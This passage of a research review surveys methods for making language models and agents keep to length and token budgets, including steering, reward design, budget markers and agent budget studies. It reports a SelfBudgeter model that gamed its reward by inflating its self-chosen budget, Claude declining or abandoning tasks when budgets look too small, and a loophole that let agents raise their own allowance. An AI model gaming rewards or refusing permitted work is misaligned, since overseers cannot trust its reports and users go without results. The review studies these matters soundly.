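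The researchers measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best predictions came from the second layer, using the output of attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. In the main comparison of eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, R² there was between 0.94 and 0.99 in every case but one, which was 0.73.

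These outputs were very short. The reference summaries kept an average of 45% of the original sentence, and one example shortens a 22-word sentence to 9 words. A network that can distinguish the eighth token from the ninth might not be able to distinguish the 800th from the 850th.

No single hidden unit (one number in the list) worked as a counter. In Llama 2 13B, the best of 5,120 units in that layer reached an R² of only 0.11 when the prompt stated no length, and 0.38 when it gave the length of the source, how much to keep and how much to delete. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to write summaries of a given length, the best unit reached about 0.4 regardless of the prompt.

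To test whether these units affect length, the researchers multiplied the most informative ones by fixed factors at every output token. Negative factors tended to lengthen the summaries, and positive ones to shorten them. In one example, the model's usual summary had 7 words. Multiplying ten units by 10 shortened it to 6 words, and multiplying them by −10 lengthened it to 19. Doing the same to the ten least informative units changed nothing. Human raters scored the shortened summaries slightly lower for information, 3.63 out of 5 instead of 3.70.

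The effect was less general than the position readings. With vaguer prompts, positive scaling factors didn't shorten the summaries. On models with grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design found in the newer models tested, scaling worked only after the researchers fine-tuned them.

### Why encoding length is not obeying a limit

Position could be read from the hidden states just as easily when the prompt stated no limit. For Llama 2 70B, R² was 0.99 with no length instruction and 0.97 with the most detailed one. Since the hidden states contain position even without a limit to follow, finding it there is weak evidence that the model is tracking a limit.

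To keep a limit, the model also has to compare its position with the number in the prompt, estimate how much space the remaining content needs, and then choose tokens that end the reply in time. Suppose a model has written 150 words of a 200-word answer and has three points left to make. An accurate word count helps only if it makes the model more likely to drop a point or compress all three.

The scaling experiment shows that some units can make a reply longer or shorter, but not that the model uses them to aim at a stated length. The fine-tuning results suggest that training can strengthen the connection between the stated length and these units. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and have software compare the reply's length with the limit.

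### Steering by the predicted remaining length

*Length Value Model* takes this second approach. Its method, LenVM, uses a separate, usually smaller model that reads the reply as the main model writes it and predicts how many tokens are still to come. The researchers collected up to 16 finished replies to each prompt as training data. These replies need no human labels because the number of tokens left is known at every point.

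LenVM predicts a compressed version of that number:

value = −(1 − γ^r)

Here *r* is the number of tokens left and γ is a constant just below 1. For Qwen2.5, γ is 0.997, so the value is −0.03 when 10 tokens are left, −0.26 at 100 and −0.95 at 1,000. The value always stays between −1 and 0, so very long replies don't dominate the training.

To reach an exact length, the software does the following for each token:

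1. The main model proposes up to 15 likely next tokens.
2. LenVM predicts the remaining length after each of them.
3. The software picks the token whose prediction is closest to the number of tokens left before the target.

For a minimum, the software instead picks the token with the longest predicted continuation, and for a maximum, the one with the shortest. These are the Length Scores on the token version of LIFEBENCH before and after steering:

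| Main model | "Exactly" | "At most" | "At least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.6 → 62.6 | 92.1 → 93.0 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 → 64.8 | 98.5 → 96.1 | 89.1 → 99.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.8 → 67.2 | 87.0 → 99.4 | 99.3 → 99.8 |

Scores on exact targets roughly doubled, and all three steered models beat the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, which scored 53.2. The closed models also had trouble staying under a maximum number of tokens, and Opus 4.6 without thinking scored only 51.5 on "at most" targets. When Qwen2.5-7B had eight calls to revise its reply and LenVM steered each attempt, its score on exact targets reached 83.6, and its replies missed the target length by 6% on average.

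With LenVM alone, Qwen2.5-7B's average miss was still 44%, down from 71%. The scores also measure only length. The rule for maximums favours the shortest continuation even when the reply is far below the limit, which would worry me more if the scores measured content.

 A reply steered this way may leave out material that would have fitted.

A gentler version makes tokens with shorter predicted continuations more probable without forcing the choice. On mathematics problems, it kept more correct answers than other ways of reaching the same average length:

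| Test | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Stated limit with a matching cap | 333 | 39.7% |
| MATH-500 | LenVM | 317 | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | Making the end-of-sequence token more probable | 307 | 28.6% |
| MATH-500 | LenVM | 306 | 45.6% |
| GSM8K | Stated limit with a matching cap | 198 | 81.0% |
| GSM8K | LenVM | 192 | 86.3% |

Raising the probability of the end-of-sequence token did worst, presumably because it makes the model more likely to stop without changing what it writes before then. LenVM also affects earlier choices. In mathematical reasoning, words such as "wait" and "try" tended to raise the predicted remaining length, while "therefore" and "clearly" tended to lower it.

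Steering slows generation. Consulting LenVM at every token made replies take 4.55 times as long, but skipping it where the main model's next-token prediction was already fairly confident reduced this to 1.9 times. Steering also requires access to the model's token probabilities at every step, so it mostly suits people who run their own models.

### Rewarding a model for following a number

Training can teach the main model to control length by itself. Some methods teach it to follow whatever numeric length limit the prompt gives. Others make its outputs shorter in general, without letting the user choose a length in the prompt.

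In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to think for the number of tokens stated in the prompt. Each prompt ended with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with a random number between 100 and 4,000. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

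Their reward for an exact length is:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − actual length|

They set α to 0.0003, so each token of error costs 0.0003 points. After 700 training steps with this reward, they trained the model for another 120 with a reward for staying under a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (α × (target − actual length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1)

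They give the value of α only for the exact reward. Assuming the same value for both, these are the rewards when the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens:

| Attempt | Exact reward | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,200 tokens | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.60 | 0 |

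Under the exact reward, a correct answer that misses the target length by 2,000 tokens scores higher than a wrong answer of the perfect length. Under the maximum reward, the score doesn't drop suddenly at the limit. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, an attempt of 1,001 tokens scores almost the same as one of 999, so the reward encourages brevity but doesn't specifically encourage stopping just before the limit.

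On mathematics problems, the exact version's average length was within about 3% of the target, but the root-mean-square error, in which long and short outputs can't cancel out, was 18%. It was 31% on general reasoning questions and 43% on general knowledge, where the errors were largest when the target required more thinking than the questions needed. Another 500 training steps reduced the three errors to 10%, 17% and 33%, but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets.

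Aggarwal and Welleck report that the exact version was about 1% less accurate than a comparison model trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length reward, and that the maximum version matched the comparison model. The loss is larger on hard problems, and also larger when measured against the model they started from, which was trained with a 24,000-token context. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 40.2%, the comparison model 32.1%, the exact version 24.8% and the maximum version 27.3%. At least part of the drop from the starting model therefore comes from the shorter training context rather than the length reward.

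A model from a later reproduction stayed within its length limit less reliably. Li and colleagues trained a similar small model with the maximum reward and gave it a limit of 3,600 tokens. It averaged 572 tokens on GSM8K, 1,753 on MATH-500 and 5,214 on AIME 2025, the only one of the three tests where the limit was tight. The AIME average was 45% over the limit. They started from a different model, so the original might have done better.

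*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes applying the two rewards to a commercial reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, with about 300 steps of the exact reward and then about 100 of the maximum one. Training used only five token budgets (1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384), which was meant to speed up learning.

### Reminders of the remaining budget

A limit stated at the start of the prompt may be thousands of tokens away by the time the model has to use it. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses software to insert special tokens as the model writes, marking how much of the budget is left. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a marker appears after every 250, showing that seven eighths remain, then six eighths, and so on. Because the markers stand for fractions, the same small set works for any budget.

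Training began with fine-tuning on 41,000 examples with the markers in place, followed by reinforcement learning. Correctness made up 70% of the maximum reward, the answer's format 15% and length 15%. The length reward falls with the square of the relative error, and 16 times as fast for outputs that are too long. With a 2,000-token budget, a 1,600-token output gets 96% of the length reward, a 2,400-token output gets 36%, and a 2,500-token output gets none.

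Training started with a budget of 6,000 tokens and moved down to 2,000, then finished with a mixture of budgets. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter version on MATH-500:

| Training so far | Finished within 2,000 | Finished within 6,000 | Accuracy at 2,000 | Accuracy at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000-token budget only | 47.0% | 76.2% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| Down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 97.2% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
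| Mixed budgets added | 79.8% | 95.0% | 81.6% | 87.4% |

After training, the model still exceeded the 2,000-token limit on a fifth of the problems. Software cut those attempts off and forced an answer. The accuracy figures include these forced answers.

Training did not generally reduce accuracy. On MATH-500 and another mathematics test, the trained models scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals under the same budgets. On AIME 2024, the small model's score rose from 14.8% to 16.3% with a budget of 2,000 tokens and stayed at 28.9% with 10,000.

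Wen and colleagues also tried training without markers and with markers at fixed intervals. Markers at the eight fractions gave the best accuracy, and a marker every 250 tokens worked better than one every 50, perhaps because more frequent markers interrupt the reasoning.

### Letting the model choose the number

In SelfBudgeter, the model writes a token budget before starting on the problem, then tries to keep to it. The user can see roughly how long the answer will take, or set a different budget.

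The reward discourages budgets larger than the original model needed for a correct answer, and penalises outputs whose length is too far from the budget. Li and colleagues found that when the tolerance allowed an output to be up to 50% shorter than its budget, the model learned to inflate the budget and write near the bottom of the permitted range. They fixed this by starting with a very loose tolerance and steadily tightening it to 10%.

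| Test | Original accuracy | Original tokens | SelfBudgeter accuracy | SelfBudgeter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.1% | 2,865 | 84.1% | 1,232 |
| MATH-500 | 74.9% | 5,327 | 78.5% | 2,327 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.2% | 14,444 | 21.1% | 4,288 |

Much of the saving on easy problems came without the length rewards. A version trained only for correct answers in the right format averaged 1,258 tokens on GSM8K. The same version averaged 11,095 tokens on AIME 2025, so the length rewards mattered much more there.

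A different version, which had learned the format from GSM8K solutions, had the best figures for keeping to the budget. About 96% of its outputs were within 50% of the budget it had chosen, and 65% were within 20%. But it was less accurate, scoring 76.3% on GSM8K. When the researchers set budgets of 50 to 2,000 tokens themselves, its average output length rose steadily with the budget but didn't equal it. A user would need test runs to find which budget produces the desired length.

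### Penalties that fix one length

If the aim is just to save tokens, training can penalise length without stating a limit in the prompt. The size of the penalty is hard to choose, because one that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes the model answer fewer questions correctly.

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty also fails to keep up with changes in the model's abilities during training. They treat length as a constraint and adjust the penalty as the model trains. Such methods generally raise the penalty while outputs are longer than the target and lower it once they are short enough. If the target is 4,000 tokens and the model averages 6,000, the penalty grows. If the average then falls to 3,500, the penalty shrinks and correctness counts for more again. The trainer no longer has to guess the penalty but still has to choose the target.

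A test in *Length Value Model* (LenVM) suggests how much accuracy a model can lose when it is trained with a length penalty. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 60.0% on AIME 2025 with an average of 6,595 tokens. A version that other researchers had trained with a length penalty used 15% fewer tokens (5,599) but scored 51.3%, almost nine points lower. The original model scored 54.2% when LenVM steered it to about the same length. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the three-point difference between the two methods could easily be chance.

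### When a training cap becomes a habit

Training can also fix a length without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning is expensive, so developers usually cap each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer scores zero. Zavidnyi and colleagues studied what this does to a model by training three small models on mathematics under different caps. They then tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025 under a range of caps. The changes in this table are in percentage points, compared with the original model under the same test cap:

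| Model | Training cap | Change at the training cap | Change at the largest test cap | Average tokens at the largest cap, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 (at 64,000) | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 (at 64,000) | 27,320 → 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 (at 16,000) | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 (at 16,000) | 6,850 → 1,900 |
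| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 (at 16,000) | 6,110 → 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 (at 16,000) | 6,110 → 1,970 |

The version of Qwen3.5-4B trained under a 4,000-token cap did much better than the original when limited to 4,000 tokens and much worse when limited to 64,000. At the 64,000-token limit, it used on average only about 1,000 tokens more than the training cap. The same reversal appeared in all 18 training runs, three for each row of the table. Zavidnyi and colleagues call it "budget internalization".

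A developer who tested only at the training cap would see a large improvement but not the loss of accuracy at higher limits. Much of the improvement comes from finishing within the limit, since the original Qwen model never finished an AIME problem within 4,000 tokens. A user who later gives the trained model a higher limit can't expect it to regain the original model's accuracy.

The habit lowers scores less on other tasks. The version trained under the 8,000-token cap lost 2.2 points on graduate-level science questions and 1.0 on programming at 64,000 tokens. Its average output fell from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on the science questions and from 38,320 to 8,310 on programming. For someone who mainly needs those tasks, the shorter output is worth the lost points.

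#### How training scores truncated attempts

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the 8,000-token training of Qwen3.5-4B and changed how it treated attempts that reached the cap. These are the AIME scores:

| Treatment of truncated attempts | Accuracy at 8,000 | Accuracy at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Score of zero | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Left out of the training update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
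| Growing penalty over the last 512 tokens | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced answer, scored like any other | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 11 points either way, so the small differences are not reliable. Leaving truncated attempts out of the update did not solve the problem, probably because only attempts that finished in time could earn a reward. Forcing an answer let long attempts earn a reward too, which preserved nearly all of the original model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens but removed the gain at 8,000.

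The comparison may put forced answers at a slight disadvantage. The test gave no credit for truncated outputs, so at 8,000 tokens this version didn't get the forced ending used in its training.

Reducing the number of truncated attempts also helped. At a cap of 8,000 tokens, the original model failed to finish 79% of the problems in the usual training set but only 24% of those in GSM8K. After training on GSM8K, it scored 20.7% at 8,000 tokens and 72.0% at 64,000. A penalty for drifting from the original model had a similar effect, with scores of 32.4% and 70.1% at the same two limits. No version kept both the full gain at the training cap and the original accuracy at 64,000.

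#### Short examples and cut-off examples

The effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on two sets of its own correct solutions. In one set, the reasoning had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. In the other, the researchers had cut off longer reasoning at 4,096 tokens and forced an answer.

At 64,000 tokens, the version trained on naturally short solutions scored 83.0%, about the same as the original model, while the version trained on cut-off solutions scored 40.4%. At 8,000 tokens, the first scored 7.8% and the second scored 18.5%.

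The model therefore learns something more specific than the average length of its training examples. Solutions that end naturally within 4,000 tokens probably come mostly from easier problems, so they don't train the model to stop early on hard ones. The cut-off solutions train it to answer after about 4,000 tokens even when the reasoning isn't finished.

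## Limits on agents that work over many steps

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. The model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model processes the whole conversation again before its next step. A job can take hundreds of requests to the model, so users who want to control its total cost need a budget that covers all of them. As with a single reply, they can state the limit in the prompt, enforce it, or do both.

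### What counts towards the budget

The model writes its thinking and tool calls, and it reads the tool results and the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation often accounts for the largest share of tokens because the software sends it again with every request. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote.

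Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which Claude checks a code repository for security problems, with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | Tokens sent to the model | Of which new tool results | Tokens the model wrote | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 7,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

The job uses 19,000 tokens of the budget: 15,000 that Claude wrote and 4,000 of tool results. Anthropic counts each piece of text only once, when it is new, so the roughly 17,000 tokens of history that the software resent don't count.

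Researchers use other rules, which would give different totals for the same job:

- Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, count only what the agent writes, which comes to 15,000 tokens.
- *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) counts all input each time but weights it by price, at 0.17 of an output token. The total is about 18,500.
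- Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, count everything again at every request, which comes to about 35,800.

The gap widens as the job gets longer. If an agent adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation at each of 40 steps, it adds 200,000 tokens of new text, but the software resends 3.9 million tokens of old text. A budget of a million tokens would be more than enough under Anthropic's rule but far too small under the last one.

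### Who keeps the tally

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) points out that an agent cannot see its own token count unless the software reports it, so the software has to count the tokens.

Software can enforce a token budget less abruptly than by cutting an agent off mid-sentence. The software in *Thinking Costs Tokens* counts the tokens in the next prompt, reserves enough for the longest possible reply, and refuses the request if the total could exceed the budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, instead lowers the cap on the next reply to the number of tokens left. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so they can't both use the same tokens. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing work over.

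The software can also warn the model before the budget runs out. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the software inserts a notice telling the model to finish when the remaining budget falls below a threshold that covers at least two typical requests. It ends the run when the remaining budget is too small for one typical request.

### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic launched task budgets as a test feature with Claude Opus 4.7. A task budget is an advisory token limit for a whole job. Anthropic's servers update a countdown of the remaining tokens as Claude reads and writes, which is meant to help Claude prioritize its work and finish with a usable result. The smallest budget allowed is 20,000 tokens.

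According to Anthropic, Claude may exceed its task budget when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. Anthropic recommends an enforced cap of at least 64,000 tokens on each request at the two highest effort settings. Forty requests with a 64,000-token cap could produce 2.56 million tokens, whatever the task budget. A user who needs a firm limit on the whole job has to add up the tokens and stop sending requests when the total gets too high.

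According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, replies don't include the remaining budget, so users who want to match Claude's countdown have to calculate it themselves. They can also send a figure for the remaining budget with each request. This is useful when their software has replaced part of the conversation with a summary, because the server can't count text that is no longer there. But if the software resends the full conversation and also subtracts the tokens spent so far from the figure, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes earlier than it needs to.

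In the same version, Anthropic warned against setting a budget that is plainly too small. Given 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours, Claude may decline the task, do only a small part of it, or stop early. Anthropic advised users who saw unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes. An unrealistic budget can therefore leave the user with no result, whereas in the earlier tests on single replies the model usually exceeded the limit.

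Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude should behave but gives no figures showing how often Claude stays within a budget or whether the countdown improves its work.

### A placebo test of stating the limit

Nabi and colleagues measured the effect of stating a budget separately from the effect of enforcing it. They ran agents 5,835 times, each time to fix a bug in a short Python program. The model had up to ten turns. On each turn, it wrote a complete corrected program, and the software reported how many hidden tests the program passed. Most runs used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

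The researchers based the limits on the cost of a typical first attempt. The main test used 136 problems and a limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. It compared five conditions, with 544 runs in each:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Limit enforced? | Problems solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
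| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| An irrelevant sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The irrelevant sentence, which said the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, was a placebo. It was about as long as the budget sentence, so comparing the two separates the effect of the budget information from the effect of adding any sentence.

Enforcing the limit without mentioning it lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15.4 to 25.0. It also reduced the tokens used per solved problem by a factor of almost twelve. Without a limit, a quarter of the runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Most of the saving came from stopping such runs early.

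Stating the enforced limit did no better than adding an irrelevant sentence as a placebo. The difference was −2.8 points, with an interval of −6.2 to +0.7. Scores were 4.4 points higher with the limit stated than with no added sentence, and 7.2 points higher with the placebo. Without the placebo, the 4.4-point gain would have looked like a benefit of stating the limit.

It isn't clear why an irrelevant sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues think any extra sentence may have changed the model's behaviour, but they tested only one, and its mention of an evaluation could have mattered. They suggest repeating the test with various irrelevant sentences.

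Other versions of the budget message didn't help either. Showing the agent its remaining budget at every turn gave a success rate of 58.0%, compared with 58.7% for an irrelevant line at every turn. Three other wordings scored between 54.3% and 58.7%. These tests had only 138 runs per condition, so they could have missed a modest effect. In a larger test with a limit of about one attempt, the budget sentence scored 4.2 points below the placebo (interval −8.1 to −0.2).

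#### What the unenforced limit shows

When the prompt stated the 1,532-token limit but nothing enforced it, the agents averaged 9,281 tokens, six times the limit. Well over half of all the tokens came from the 121 runs, out of 544, in which the agent reached the 40,000-token ceiling. Many of the other runs probably stayed within 1,532 tokens, since more than half of the runs solved the problem within that limit when the software enforced it.

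The agents also had no easy way to give up. After a failed attempt, the software sent the test results and waited for another program. A run ended when the agent solved the problem, reached one of the limits, or sent three replies without any code. An agent that had already used its stated budget could obey it almost only by refusing to write code. Stating a limit didn't stop runaway attempts, but this is little evidence about whether a model would have used a "finish" button if it had one.

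#### How far the result applies

An agent with only one or two attempts has almost nothing to plan. It can't skip a less important part of the job or save tokens for a final report, which are the main reasons for showing an agent its budget. The stated budget was also higher than what the agent could spend, because the software reserved 512 tokens for each reply and refused any request that might go over. Runs with an enforced limit used only about 600 tokens on average. One of the alternative wordings subtracted the reserve from the stated budget and scored 58.7%, so correcting the figure made little difference.

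The second model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, was too weak to add much evidence. It solved 11.1% of problems without a limit and none with one. Nabi and colleagues had planned to run their main test on a leading commercial model fixing bugs in full software repositories, but they had no budget for it. Their advice that operators needn't worry about the wording of budget messages is reasonable for small open models on short repairs, but the experiment can't show that it holds for a stronger agent that works for hours.

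### Predicting how much is left to do

A stronger agent can use a countdown well only if it can judge how much the rest of the job will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, real software bugs, and a simulated warehouse.

They first let each agent work without a budget constraint and recorded the run. They then replayed the run to the same model up to each turn and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. These are the results for the software bugs:

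| Model | Bugs fixed | Ranges that contained the true amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

The model that fixed the most bugs didn't give the best estimates. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

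The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, too late to save much of the budget.

Even these late warnings have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also raised the most false alarms.

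Training improved the models' predictions of success or failure much more than their estimates of amounts. On the box-pushing puzzle, a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%, while the share of its ranges that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to 47%. The 47% figure applies only to that puzzle, although the abstract presents it as a ceiling. In further tests, the trained model reached 56.7% on the search questions and 78.5% on the cost of running the warehouse. Little of what the models learned carried over from one kind of task to another.

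*BAGEN* tests prediction. An agent that predicts poorly could still obey a limit by stopping when the countdown gets low, but it would often start work it can't finish with its remaining tokens.

### Running out of a large budget

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, and a budget of 5 million tokens to label them all. Calling a language model for every item would have far exceeded the budget, so the agent had to build another labelling tool, such as a small trained model or a set of rules, and run it on all the items. Ten models did three such jobs twice each, for 60 runs.

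The instructions said that the software would end the run when the token budget ran out, and the agents could check the remaining amount with a tool at any time. The software still had to stop 21 of the 60 runs at the limit, and eight of those had not delivered a results file. Four of the eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking the budget between steps doesn't help much when a single step can use all that remains. In one of those four runs, a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned keeping an eye on the budget, but the agent then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

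Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without stopping them at the limit. Some results improved a great deal. For detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details rose from 0.184 to 0.386.

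Across the whole experiment, though, the larger allowance made less difference. In the original 60 runs, 48 scored clearly worse than the same model did when it labelled a sample of items one at a time, and substituting the repeated runs lowered that number only to 47. Most agents had chosen a poor method, and more tokens didn't fix that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file, treated them as the whole job, and submitted 49 answers with almost all of its token budget unused.

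The improvements also may not be due entirely to removing the limit. The researchers repeated only the runs that had run out of tokens, and a second attempt at a bad run will often go better by chance. Repeating the same runs with the limit still enforced would have shown how much of the improvement was due to chance.

### Budgets from $1 to $50

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a larger budget helps agents do bookkeeping tasks for invented companies, such as reconciling two sets of accounts. Five models did each task with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50, which the researchers converted into tokens at each model's prices. The prompt stated the number of tokens, and the software updated the remaining amount at every step. An agent that ran out got one more turn to submit an answer.

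| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain in score from $1 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | +43.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | +9.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | +4.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | +2.8 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a $1 budget and 55.2% with $50. The researchers attribute gains like this to how few tokens the expensive models get for $1, but that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same allowance as Claude Fable 5 and its score fell far less at $1. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol needs fewer tokens for these tasks or adapts better when tokens are short.

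When told they had $50, the largest budget, the agents usually finished well before spending it all. The limit affected between 0% and 16.9% of runs, depending on the model. The paper reports that the models used 64.7% of this budget on average, but that figure probably describes Claude Fable 5 alone. Fable spent an average of $32.36 per run, which is 64.7% of $50, while Muse Spark 1.1 averaged $5.25, or 10.5%.

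Benchek and colleagues also compared a visible budget of 5 million tokens with unlimited token use. All three models they tested scored slightly higher with the budget, though they don't report by how much. The researchers suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer, while a model without one keeps exploring and may end up with a worse one. But the budget was also enforced, so enforcement alone could have raised the scores by ending runs before they went wrong.

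### Training agents to keep to a budget

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to work within whatever budget the prompt stated. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on tasks that involve writing code to operate simulated apps. The budget limited tokens, tool calls or steps, and the software reported the total and remaining amounts at every turn.

Before this training, the models managed their budgets badly. With a limit of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within it and the smaller one 19%. When the limit was in tokens and nothing enforced it, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time. Training that rewarded only completed tasks helped somewhat, but many runs still went over budget, even though the prompt stated the budget throughout.

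Penalties for exceeding the budget worked better, but the results depended on the form of the penalty. The table shows how four of the reward functions score a run that exceeds its budget by 50%. All four give 1 for a success within the budget and 0 for a failure within it. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each method's rate of success within the budget fell below the best method's.

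| Treatment of overspending | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Penalty on a curve | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Penalty in a straight line | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

The straight-line penalty is probably too mild, since a success that runs 50% over budget still earns three quarters of the full reward. The fixed penalty was generally the best at keeping agents within their budgets, but it may have made them too cautious to finish some tasks. The smallest average gap, 2.9 points, came from combining the straight-line penalty with a second one that increased when the model exceeded a particular budget too often.

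Stopping each training run at the budget did worse than letting it continue and giving it no reward, with average gaps of 7.6 and 3.3 points. When a run continues, the model can learn from the steps it took after the budget ran out.

The agents trained with budget penalties changed how they worked as well as when they stopped. With a limit of 10 steps, they made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. The model trained only to complete tasks made about one per step under both limits. The prompt had advised all the models to combine calls, but only those trained with budget penalties did this more when they had fewer steps. They also did better than the untrained models with budgets they hadn't seen in training, and on a different set of tasks.

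None of the methods produced perfect obedience, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Most of their comparisons use a single training run per method, so repeat runs could change the ranking of the best few.

### Whether the findings conflict

These studies are mostly compatible with the placebo experiment, because none of them tested whether stating an enforced budget helps. *Agent in a Bottle* and *APEX-Accounting* stated the budget in every run, so neither compared stated budgets with hidden ones. *BAGEN* asked for predictions. Lamb and colleagues showed the budget to every model and varied the training. The results from their untrained models support the view that a small model gains little from a budget message alone.

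A limit can hurt performance at one size and be harmless or even useful at another, which accounts for the closest thing to a conflict among these results. In *APEX-Accounting*, agents did slightly better with a visible 5-million-token budget than with unlimited spending, whereas enforcing a limit in the placebo experiment lowered scores by 20 points. The limit in the placebo experiment was tight enough to stop many runs after an attempt or two. The 5-million-token budget was more than Claude Fable 5 could buy for $50, and few of the runs used up that much.

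Stating the budget probably matters more on long jobs, because an agent with 5 million tokens can save some for delivering a result. The eight runs in *Agent in a Bottle* that delivered nothing show how much agents could gain from doing this. But those agents already had the budget in their instructions and a tool for checking it, so the information alone wasn't enough. The training results suggest that models can learn to use this information.

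Settling the question would require testing a leading model on long tasks under the same five conditions. Nabi and colleagues have prepared the software and selected the tasks for a version with full code repositories, but they haven't run it.
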